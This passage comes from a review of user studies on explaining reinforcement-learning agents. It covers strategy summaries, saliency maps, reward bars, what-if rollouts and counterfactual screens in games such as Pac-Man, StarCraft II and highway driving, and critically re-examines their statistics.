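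The method still needs the hand-drawn graph but adds two parts. A small decision tree imitates the agent's policy and provides the threshold at which the agent would have acted differently. A recurrent neural network uses a sequence of past states and actions to predict the later action that most depends on the present one. When the agent trains a soldier, the explanation is now that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers, so training one is more desirable, to make an attack possible.

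This text is roughly one line from a description of the agent's own future. The network learns from the agent's recorded trajectories, so the attack is a forecast of real behaviour and not just sound advice about the game. But the text leaves out when the attack will come, what will happen before it and whether it will succeed. It also gives only the condition under which the agent would have chosen to build barracks, whereas a what-if rollout would impose that rejected action and show the consequences. The sentences in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* were closer to a written rollout, because the system computed both trajectories before describing them.

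Ninety people took part in the main experiment. Each went through three scenarios made with StarCraft II and saw a different kind of explanation in each, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation. They answered four questions per scenario, choosing from three actions and "I don't know".

| Scenario | Video only | Causal text | Text with the later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the enemy's base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
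| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal text in the first scenario, but only 53% fits its test results.)

The new text beat video alone in all three scenarios. It beat the older causal text significantly only in the building task, by 31 points. But in that task, participants had to say what they themselves would do next to help the agent. Knowing what the agent is preparing for helps a partner, and the text may have come close to telling people what to build. In the two scenarios where people predicted the agent's behaviour, the new text beat the causal text by 7 and 9 points, which could be due to chance.

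Those gains could also have come from either the threshold or the later action, since the new text added both. People can apply the threshold, "fewer than 18 soldiers", to a new clip without thinking about the future. A third version with the threshold but no later action would have separated the two effects.

Causal text did less well here than in the first study. Its advantage over video alone was significant only in the first scenario (p = 0.019), in a test that treats each person's four answers as independent. A test on each person's total gives p = 0.056. Causal text did better than video alone in all three scenarios, so this study weakly supports the earlier result.

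Language models can now write explanations without a hand-drawn graph. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of a trajectory, predicted the next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the proposed method's explanations than with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds of text. The smallest of these three effects was an odds ratio of 4, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the method's explanations and those written by human experts. But participants answered the same question before and after reading, which is an easier test than the new clips that Madumal and colleagues used.

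### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed the same experiment at greater length. Because StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions and viewers easily miss the important ones, the researchers built a small strategy game instead. The agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as enemy forts and friendly cities, and must attack one of them. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

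The reward bars split the Q-value for each of the four targets into six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts. To make the saliency maps, the program changes one property of one object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering the object's health by 30%. It then measures how much each bar changes, and objects that cause larger changes appear brighter.

The 124 participants were university students who had never taken a course in AI and were not studying computer science. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave a reason. They saw the agent's choice and any explanation for it only after answering, so they had to base their predictions on what they had learned from earlier moves.

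At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored these mental models, giving 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, prefers attacking enemies to attacking friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer insights and deducted some for misconceptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points. Each display may still help on its own. Each group had about 31 people, and scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so a gap of less than roughly 16 points would not have reached significance. If each display added 11 or 12 points, only their combined effect would be large enough to detect. Pooling the groups supports this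 explanation. The 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086).

People also seem to have learned different things from the two displays. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

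Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw that Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". During training the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its Q-values still included penalties for such accidents after the random moves had stopped. They therefore predicted future harm to friends, although the agent now attacked friends only when it had no other target. A rollout would not have shown this flaw, because the accidents no longer happened. This is a good reason to combine reward bars with rollouts, as Amitai and colleagues later did.

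People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The design caused part of this burden, because the group with both displays had four rows of saliency maps to look at, while the saliency-only group had one.

### Predictions worse than guessing

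Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Each of the four groups did best at several of the 14 decisions, and no group improved during the session. At three decisions, the people with both displays did worst and those with no explanation did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations gave that reason, while one with both displays tried to weigh the agent's health, which objects were friendly and the enemies' health, and chose wrongly.

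At several decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing among four objects. In two cases the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and in one of these everyone in the reward-bar group was wrong. In another case the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city and attacked something else. At least 77% of participants got this wrong. One explained that "before attacking you need to save your territory first".

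The low scores suggest that participants shared a wrong idea, as in Frost and colleagues' four-room experiment. Here, they assumed that the agent would play as they would. But the agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy, probably because none of its six types of reward was for damaging a tank. Reward bars could reveal the missing reward. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, the two groups that saw the bars did better than the two that did not, though they still did badly at two of the three decisions.

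The bars also changed how people made predictions. On average, those who had seen them tried to imagine the next set of bars and pick the target with the tallest in about three of 14 decisions. People with reward bars alone mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether imagining the bars helped. It would help only if people could estimate the bars correctly for a new map, and someone trying to imagine the next rollout would face the same difficulty.

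### Is predicting the next action a fair test?

A low score on this test may reflect the quality of the agent's play more than any fault in the explanation, because a capable agent may find good moves that people would not consider. But at four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right, presumably because the agent did the obvious thing. The average over all decisions therefore depends heavily on how many obvious and surprising moves the researchers included. Anderson and colleagues warn that combining the two kinds of move cancels out real effects.

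Right-or-wrong scoring adds to the problem, especially in complex games. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) proposes other ways to analyse predictions and tries them on the tank game and on a board game with 36 possible actions. In the board game, guessing would be right less than 3% of the time, and someone who understood the agent's plan could easily choose a square that suited it almost as well as the agent's choice. One remedy is to give partial credit based on the difference in Q-value between the predicted and actual actions. This would separate near misses from serious misunderstandings, but it relies on the agent's Q-values, which may be wrong in the way the "paranoid" tank's were.

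The case for keeping the test is that people who oversee an agent have to foresee what it will do, however well it plays. An overseer who expects the tank to defend the city will not step in to defend it. If the overseer cares about the city, the extra points the agent earns by ignoring the threat do not help. People also need explanations most for surprising moves, since common sense is enough for the obvious ones.

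This reply seems right about which decisions matter, but it does not require people to name every move. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe their aim as helping users decide when they would want an agent to act for them. For that purpose, knowing that the agent will leave cities undefended is more useful than knowing which of three forts it will attack. Researchers could ask about such consequences directly, and report results for surprising and obvious decisions separately. Surprising decisions test an explanation better, because people who rely on common sense get them wrong. By that standard, the failures in the tank game are evidence against the displays and cannot be explained by the choice of task alone.

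Dodge and colleagues instead suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its world, and they moved on to an agent that plays a StarCraft II game by planning with a search tree. They kept the prediction questions, but mainly to make users guess the agent's move before seeing it. If answering such questions helps people learn, it also helped the group without explanations in the tank experiment, so the comparison may understate how much the displays would help someone who watches without answering questions.

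## Experiments on strategy summaries and saliency maps

In the tank experiment, the average score depended heavily on which 14 decisions the researchers included. Anyone demonstrating an agent's behaviour must also choose which decisions to show, because a single game can contain thousands and viewers will watch only a few minutes. A strategy summary automates this choice. In the main experiment that combined summaries with saliency maps, choosing better moments to show helped people much more than adding maps did.

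### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the best-known algorithm for making a summary. It runs the trained agent through many simulated games and scores the importance of each state s:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions a available in that state, so a high score means that a wrong move would have serious consequences. The algorithm keeps the k highest-scoring states and cuts a short clip around each. In the Pac-Man experiments it picked five clips from 50 games. Each clip lasted 40 states and ended ten states after the important one.

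Similar moments tend to have similar scores, so this basic version can fill a summary with near-copies of one scene. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Suppose there is room for two clips, and Pac-Man meets four situations in this order (the Q-values are invented):

| Situation | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
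|---|---|---|---|
| A: ghost one step to the left | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| B: empty corridor | 310 | 300 | 10 |
| C: power pill within reach, no ghost near | 420 | 280 | 140 |
| D: ghost one step to the left, further along | 290 | 50 | 240 |

Both versions begin with A and B, then replace B with C. The basic version then compares D with C, the least important clip, and replaces C with D because D's importance of 240 is more than C's 140, so viewers see two escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares D with A, which D resembles, and rejects D because 240 is less than A's 260, so viewers see one escape and one power pill.

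One weakness is that the scores come from the agent's own Q-values. An agent that has not learned to avoid ghosts will value all moves near a ghost about equally, so the summary may omit the scenes that would expose the problem. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents. They also note that the formula works badly when there are many possible actions, since one of them is nearly always terrible. Several later studies use the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, and *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds criteria other than value gaps.

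### Choosing the better of two agents

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. A random guess had a 50% chance of being correct.

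The first experiment had 40 participants, who each used three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and opening clips, which show what a person would see if they watched the agent from the start until they ran out of time. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times the odds with random clips and 12 times the odds with opening clips. An odds ratio of 2.4 would, for example, raise accuracy from 60% to 78%. The opening clips were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between the weakest and strongest agents. Participants seem to have judged the strongest agent's early moves too risky.

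A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. The two versions did not differ significantly in the other comparisons, and both beat random clips.

Participants explained that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which a ghost caught it, which suggests that a result can depend on one clip out of five. Random summaries varied between participants, but everyone seems to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of how the method would do with other agents than a reader might infer from the odds ratios.

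Viewers can also do the task fairly easily without understanding the policy, since they can recognise skilful play without being able to predict the next move. HIGHLIGHTS has still become a common benchmark. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares it with written summaries, and *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares it with a tool that lets users request clips of particular behaviour.

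### Adding saliency maps to the clips

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested strategy summaries and saliency maps together on three neural-network agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost ate it.

The 133 participants were divided into four groups. Two groups saw clips around randomly sampled states, which tend to be those the agent encounters most often. The other two saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. In each pair, one group also saw green highlighting over the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision.

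In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers gave points for correct objects and deducted points for wrong ones. For the power-pill agent, participants earned a point each for power pills and Pac-Man, who counted because the agents relied mainly on what was around him. In the second task, participants chose the better player from each of three pairs of agents.

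| What participants saw | Object score, summed over three agents | Chose the better agent (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Summary | 2.50 | 70% |
| Summary with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Summaries improved the object score whether or not people also had saliency maps (p < 0.001 with maps, p = 0.008 without). They improved the choice of agent significantly only for people without maps (p = 0.014). People who saw random clips alone did little better than guessing.

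Saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure. The closest result was in the choice of agent, where adding them to random clips raised accuracy from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). But adding them to random clips also roughly halved the object score. Huber and colleagues used one-sided tests for a benefit, which gave p = 0.965 for this comparison. A one-sided test for harm would have given roughly 0.04, so there is some evidence that saliency maps on random clips made people worse at naming what mattered. This is only one of several comparisons, though, and the result could be due to chance.

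In their written descriptions, people with saliency maps more often noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man, and people with summaries more often identified the agents' goals. The descriptions scored 1.50 with summaries alone and 2.13 with summaries and maps, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

Participants made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and fewer still in the second. Some found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. Better instructions might prevent that misunderstanding. A more basic problem is that the maps barely changed with the action they were supposed to explain,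 and a viewer can't learn why the agent went left from a map that would look much the same if it had gone right.

People who know more about AI may benefit more from saliency maps. Among the 17 participants with advanced AI experience, those with saliency maps chose the better agent more often than those without. Each group had only four or five such participants, so this result is only a reason to run a proper test with experts.

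### The tunnel in Breakout

People can also misread a saliency map that looks clear. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball to the top rows. Saliency maps of trained agents can strongly highlight the tunnel, which can lead people to conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

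Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by moving the tunnel. They reflected the brick pattern from left to right, and in a second version also reflected the ball and paddle. If the agent generally aimed at tunnels, similar highlighting should have appeared over the tunnel in its new position, but it did not in either version.

They changed the game's state and used the game to render the resulting image. Most saliency methods instead blur or cover some pixels and measure how the network's output changes. This can produce images that never occur in the game, and the network's response to them may mean very little.

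The result does not fully establish what the agent learned. It may have learned a response tied to one side of the screen, or it may aim at tunnels wherever they are, without the map showing this. A what-if rollout from the reflected state would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the ball still went towards the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how researchers use saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 used the maps to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims seemed impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers treat a map as a source of hypotheses, state what the agent has learned and what it will therefore do, and then change the game to see if they are right.

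The user studies mostly fit this advice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), saliency maps helped viewers notice that an agent relied on hints planted on the screen, a hypothesis that a developer could then check. Saliency maps have been less successful at helping people predict behaviour. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested whether they helped people predict Pac-Man's next action and, according to Huber and colleagues, found no clear advantage.

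Later researchers have partly moved on to other displays. Amitai and colleagues left saliency maps out of their COViz experiments because the maps had proved less helpful in earlier work. This choice is reasonable, but it means those experiments don't compare saliency maps with what-if rollouts. Huber and colleagues checked that their saliency maps depended on what the network had learned, so the evidence doesn't show that such maps are meaningless. The weak step is when viewers infer why the agent acts from which parts of the input it responds to.

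### Replacing the maps with reward bars

Disappointing results with saliency maps led some of the same researchers to try reward decomposition. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out that reward bars are part of how the agent decides, since it picks the action whose bars have the highest total. Saliency maps come from an analysis after training and may misrepresent the network.

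The experiments again had four groups, which saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS states, with or without reward bars. After exclusions, there were 127 participants in a highway experiment and 159 in a Pac-Man experiment. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or that it was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The groups with reward bars saw still images, because the bars differ for every state, while the others watched videos.

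Reward bars improved accuracy significantly in both experiments, with stronger evidence in Pac-Man (p < 0.001) than in the highway experiment (p between 0.014 and 0.018). HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pac-Man. Among participants who saw reward bars, choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference.

Combining HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward bars may have helped when an agent valued two things almost equally. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both displays judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars on random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. The difference between 55% and 44% is well within the margin of error. People had similar trouble with a Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.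 Even the best groups were right only about 30% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The task favoured reward bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to identify which rewards the agent prioritised, and the bars displayed almost exactly that. The Pac-Man test was also somewhat circular, because the researchers based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. In the highway experiment, the correct answers followed from the rewards used in training, so the smaller effect there is better evidence that reward bars help. Neither experiment tested whether people could predict what the agent would do.

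### Two agents from the same state

Recorded clips show only situations that the agent entered, and adding saliency maps or reward bars does not change this. In Frost and colleagues' four-room experiment, clips of critical states from the usual room badly misled people about what would happen elsewhere. Summaries also leave out the consequences of wrong moves in familiar states. HIGHLIGHTS selects a moment because those consequences would be serious, but the clip usually shows the agent making the right move.

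Comparing two agents exposes a further problem. Two good agents may have the same important states and act identically in them, so that their summaries look alike even if their policies differ in many other places. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS to find those places:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state, the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would choose.
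2. If the two choices differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on for a few steps (five or ten in the experiments).
3. The program restores the saved state, and the Leader continues until the next disagreement.
4. The agents swap roles, so that each gets to decide which parts of the game they visit.

The program then ranks the disagreements. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, because different agents may use very different scales. The value V(s) of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there, and the importance of a disagreement is the difference in value between the last state on each branch:

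importance = |V(last Leader state) − V(last Disagreer state)|

Suppose the agents rate the Leader's last state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.3. The importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. If one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right, the importance is close to zero because they end up in almost the same position. This is true even if each agent assigns a much lower Q-value to the other's choice than to its own.

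Viewers see both agents move apart from the same point. The Leader's branch is ordinary behaviour, while the Disagreer's is a what-if rollout with a changed starting state, because its policy continues from a state that the Leader reached and the Disagreer might never have reached by itself. DISAGREEMENTS therefore shows somewhat more than recorded clips can, but it is still limited to states that one of the two agents visits.

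Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the other saw DISAGREEMENTS videos with each agent as Leader in turn. The DISAGREEMENTS group was significantly better at choosing the stronger agent in all three pairs (p < 0.001 for the two pairs that included the best agent, p = 0.018 for the third). The HIGHLIGHTS group did poorly, apparently because one clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, which participants thought looked indecisive.

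A second experiment used highway agents with different driving styles, none of which was better than the others. Each of the 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged which agent showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to contain only clips from the bottom lane. For the other pair, it did slightly but not significantly worse on one question. Overall, there is good evidence that DISAGREEMENTS helped people pick the stronger Frogger agent, but only weak evidence that it helps them describe how two agents differ.

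The Frogger result also has two possible causes. DISAGREEMENTS selects different moments than HIGHLIGHTS does, and it shows the agents together instead of in separate videos. The experiment had no third group that watched the two branches of each disagreement separately, so it cannot show whether seeing the alternatives side by side helped.

In COViz, Amitai and colleagues turned this design into a what-if rollout for a single policy by replacing the second agent with the same agent continuing after an imposed action.

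### Testing explanations on simulated viewers

HIGHLIGHTS selects a few clips without assuming how viewers will work out the whole policy from them. Lage and colleagues instead designed one summary for viewers who copy the agent's behaviour and another for viewers who infer its goal.

Before the human study, the researchers tested the summaries on two programs that stood in for the viewers. The programs and the participants answered the same questions about drug choices and the coloured grid.

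| Task | Program, matching summary | Program, other summary | People, copying summary | People, goal summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug choices | 67% or 78% | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | 78% or 100% | 11% or 22% | 38% | 37% |

(Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two programs.)

The simulations suggested that matching the summary to the viewer would make a huge difference in both tasks. For people, the choice of summary made a moderate difference in the drug task and almost none in the grid task. People also used information that the programs ignored. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only the colours mattered. Others compared the overall shapes of the patients' bar charts.

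A simulated viewer can therefore show that a summary contains enough information to work out the policy, but not that people will work it out. Its ranking of two summaries holds for people only if they reason roughly as the simulated viewer does.

The same caution applies to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024), which explains a reward function that a program has inferred from demonstrations and that may therefore be wrong. Each explanation shows part of a trajectory and an alternative from the same starting state, with the average reward for each. Three methods generate the alternatives. The first makes a few deviations and then follows the policy, much like a what-if rollout. The second searches for an alternative that scores well on six criteria, including a large difference in reward and similarity to the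 original. The third, a baseline, acts at random.

A neural network replaced human participants. It learned from 800 pairs of trajectories, represented as lists of 46 hand-picked features, and then predicted the rewards of new ones. The search method produced the most informative pairs, followed by deviating and continuing. Random alternatives were much less informative. Even so, the correlation between the network's predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60.

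No person would study 800 pairs or weigh 46 features at once. This difference between people and the network matters most for the criterion that favours short trajectories, one of the six. Giving it more weight barely helped the network or even made it worse, but people might learn much more from short clips because they can follow only a few differences at a time. The network learned most when the two trajectories had very different rewards, which may or may not be true of people. Wehner and colleagues state that their results do not show that the explanations are informative for humans, and they call for a user study.

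## Experiments on working out an agent's goals from its possible futures

How well a neural network learns about rewards from 800 pairs of trajectories is poor evidence of how well a person can learn from four pairs. Amitai and colleagues tested people directly with COViz, asking them to watch pairs of possible futures for a simulated car and judge which of two things the agent gave more weight to, such as driving fast or changing lanes.

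### How COViz picks the futures to show

In every state the agent visits, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, follows the policy for seven steps and then rewinds. In the experiments, each agent drove through 200 simulations, which produced too many pairs of futures for a person to watch. COViz therefore scores the pairs and shows only the top four, any two of which can share at most five states.

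Like the score in DISAGREEMENTS, the score for a state s compares where the two futures end:

importance(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

V is the total future reward the agent expects from a state onwards. The agent reaches s_p seven steps after choosing its own action in s, and s_q seven steps after the imposed action.

Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the two futures then came out almost identical. Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 8 points for every step in the right-hand lane and 3 for every lane change, and the program forces it out of the right-hand lane. If the car spends two steps in the next lane before it gets back, it forgoes 16 points and earns 6 for its two lane changes, so the Q-value of the imposed action is 10 points lower. The gap is large because the right-hand lane earns so much, but that same reward leads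 the agent to return to the lane. By the seventh step, the car is back with much the same prospects as if it had never left, so V(s_p) and V(s_q) are nearly equal.

The grid robot undid an imposed step to the left in the same way. Any rollout that imposes a single action can have this problem, because the policy chooses each later action from the current state and may undo the imposed one. The futures stay different only if the imposed action has a result the agent cannot easily reverse, such as a crash or another car filling the gap it left. How often this happens depends on the environment, since a lane change can usually be reversed but the loss of a queen in chess cannot.

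Ranking states by where the futures end filters out most of the uninformative pairs, but it also filters out some informative ones. A car that goes straight back to the right-hand lane shows that the agent prefers that lane, yet the formula gives the clip a score near zero because it uses only the last step. Amitai and colleagues suggest imposing a sequence of actions instead of one. The futures would then differ more, but viewers would have to watch the imposed actions for longer before seeing any that the agent chose.

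### What people learned from the rollouts

The experiments used three driving agents with different rewards, which Septon and colleagues had also used in their highway experiment.

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

For each agent, participants studied four scenes and then compared the three positive rewards in pairs. They could look back at the scenes while answering. In study 1, each person saw one kind of display for all three agents. One group saw a plain summary, which showed only clips of what the agent actually did. The others saw what-if rollouts, reward bars or both. In study 2, 49 people each saw a different display for each agent, and no one saw a plain summary.

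| Display | Study 1: correct | Study 1: people | Study 2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31% | 27 | – |
| What-if rollouts | 42% | 30 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 31 | 48% |
| Rollouts and reward bars | 64% | 27 | 63% |

The chance level here is almost certainly 33.3%, because participants could choose either of two rewards or say the agent was indifferent. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) mention the indifference option, which the earlier highway experiment also had, in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a shorter account of the same research. The example question in the COViz paper names only the two rewards, which suggests a chance level of 50%. But Amitai and colleagues describe the results for rollouts (42%) and reward bars (45%) as better than random, which could not be true if chance were 50%.

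By that standard, people who saw only the plain summary learned nothing useful about the agents' preferences, and people who saw only rollouts probably did a little better than guessing. But no agent was indifferent between any two rewards, so a participant who never chose that answer and guessed between the other two would have scored 50% on average. People who saw only rollouts or only reward bars scored lower than that.

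Amitai and colleagues write in their introduction that the studies show COViz to be beneficial by itself, but they don't report the test needed to support this, which would compare rollouts with the plain summary. They tested only the combined display against the summary (p = 0.002). The missing test would have been useful because everyone saw the same scenes for a given agent, so rollouts and the plain summary differed only in the imposed future. The gap between these two displays is 11 percentage points. Its standard error is about 4 points if each person's nine answers are independent and about 8 if they have a correlation of 0.3, so the gap might or might not have been significant.

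The shorter account of the research describes study 1 as having 90 participants and only three groups, which saw rollouts, reward bars or both. The researchers may have added the summary group later, in which case some of the gap could also come from differences between two batches of recruits.

The evidence for combining the displays is much better. In both studies, people did significantly better with both rollouts and reward bars than with either alone (p < 0.001 in each case). Practice could have helped in study 2, where the combined display always came last, but study 1 did not have this problem and the scores in the two studies were nearly the same. People scored slightly higher with reward bars alone than with rollouts alone in both studies, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064).

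The gain may arise because a bar combines how much a reward is worth with how often the agent gets it. Agent 1, for example, earns 3 points for changing lanes and 1 for driving fast. Because it prefers to stay in the right-hand lane, it might change lanes once in the next ten steps and drive fast throughout. The bar for speed would then show 10 points and the bar for lane changes only 3, and a viewer who took the taller bar to mean the more valuable reward would be wrong. Someone who also watched the car would see that it rarely changes lanes, and could allow for that. Without the bars, a viewer who saw the car move right might not be able to tell whether it prefers that lane or likes changing lanes.

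Amitai and colleagues report that the combination helped most with this kind of ambiguous agent. They call it Agent 1 and say it prefers changing lanes most and the right-hand lane second. In their table of rewards, those are Agent 3's preferences, so it is unclear which agent the combination helped with most.

The combined group may also have seen more bars than the reward-bar group. Amitai and colleagues describe the reward-bar display as showing bars for the agent's chosen action, and the combined display as showing bars for both the chosen action and the imposed one. If the reward-bar group saw only one set, part of the improvement could come from the second set rather than the video. Testing a group with both sets and no video would show whether it did.

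The choice of scenes also mattered. In a further experiment, Amitai and colleagues sampled scenes at random from the agents' drives. When a scene was informative, all the displays were useful, with no significant differences between them. With less informative scenes, only people shown the combined display did better than guessing. A developer asking "what if?" about an arbitrary moment will often pick an uninformative one, so the 40% and 42% in the main studies may somewhat overstate how useful rollouts are.

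### Altered screens in Pac-Man

A counterfactual state may indicate the agent's motive more directly than a rollout does, although it doesn't show a future. Suppose Pac-Man takes a roundabout route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have found the shortest path. If Pac-Man goes straight for the pill when the ghost is removed from the screen, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

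Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generated such images with a technique designed for turning photographs of one kind of thing into another, such as horses into zebras. They sorted game screens by the action the agent takes in them and trained a network, the generator, to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. The generator tries to minimise a sum of three terms:

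L = L_real + L_action + 10 × L_return

L_real is high when a second network can distinguish the new image from a real screen. That network also learns to predict the agent's actions, and L_action is high when it does not predict the desired action from the new image. For L_return, the generator converts the new image back to the original action, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original screen. This discourages the generator from changing anything irrelevant to the action.

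The images often failed to produce the intended action, which was their main purpose. When the researchers fed them back to the three Pac-Man agents in the study, the agents took that action for 59%, 49% and 46% of the images. With an older method for making counterfactual states, the figures were 28%, 20% and 20%. A participant who trusted the label on an image was therefore wrong about half the time with the new method and most of the time with the old one.

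The agents had different rewards and played very differently:

| Agent | Rewarded for | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ghosts | The normal game score | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear of ghosts | Every step without dying | 944 | 6,490 |

Participants saw five still screens for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action written above. Two groups also had a slider under each screen that gradually turned it into a counterfactual state, made by either the new method or the older one. Participants then chose from a list of six objects up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent. They earned a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one. Choosing Pac-Man did not affect the score, because every agent relied on his position.

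People averaged 0.80 out of 3 points with the plain screens, 1.18 with the older method's images and 1.65 with the new method's. They scored significantly higher with the new images than with either the plain screens (p = 0.001) or the older images (p = 0.038). Someone who picked one object other than Pac-Man at random would average 0.6, so the plain screens were of little use.

Each group started with 30 people. Huber and colleagues removed those who wrote nonsense, rushed, or never looked at a counterfactual state, though this last rule could not apply to the group that had none. They excluded seven people from the group with the new images, two from the group with the older images and nobody from the group with plain screens. The uneven exclusions could have inflated the benefit, but they do not account for all of it. If all seven had been kept and had scored zero, the average for the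 new images would have been 1.27.

More surprisingly, the older images seemed to help. The researchers had predicted that such unreliable images would mislead people, but their one-sided test for harm gave p = 0.953, which implies that a test for benefit would have given about 0.05. Perhaps participants paid more attention to which objects changed than to the labelled action. If ghosts keep appearing and disappearing while the pills stay put, a viewer can guess that ghosts affect the agent's choices, whether or not each image would have changed its action. That guess would be enough to name an important object but not to predict a move.

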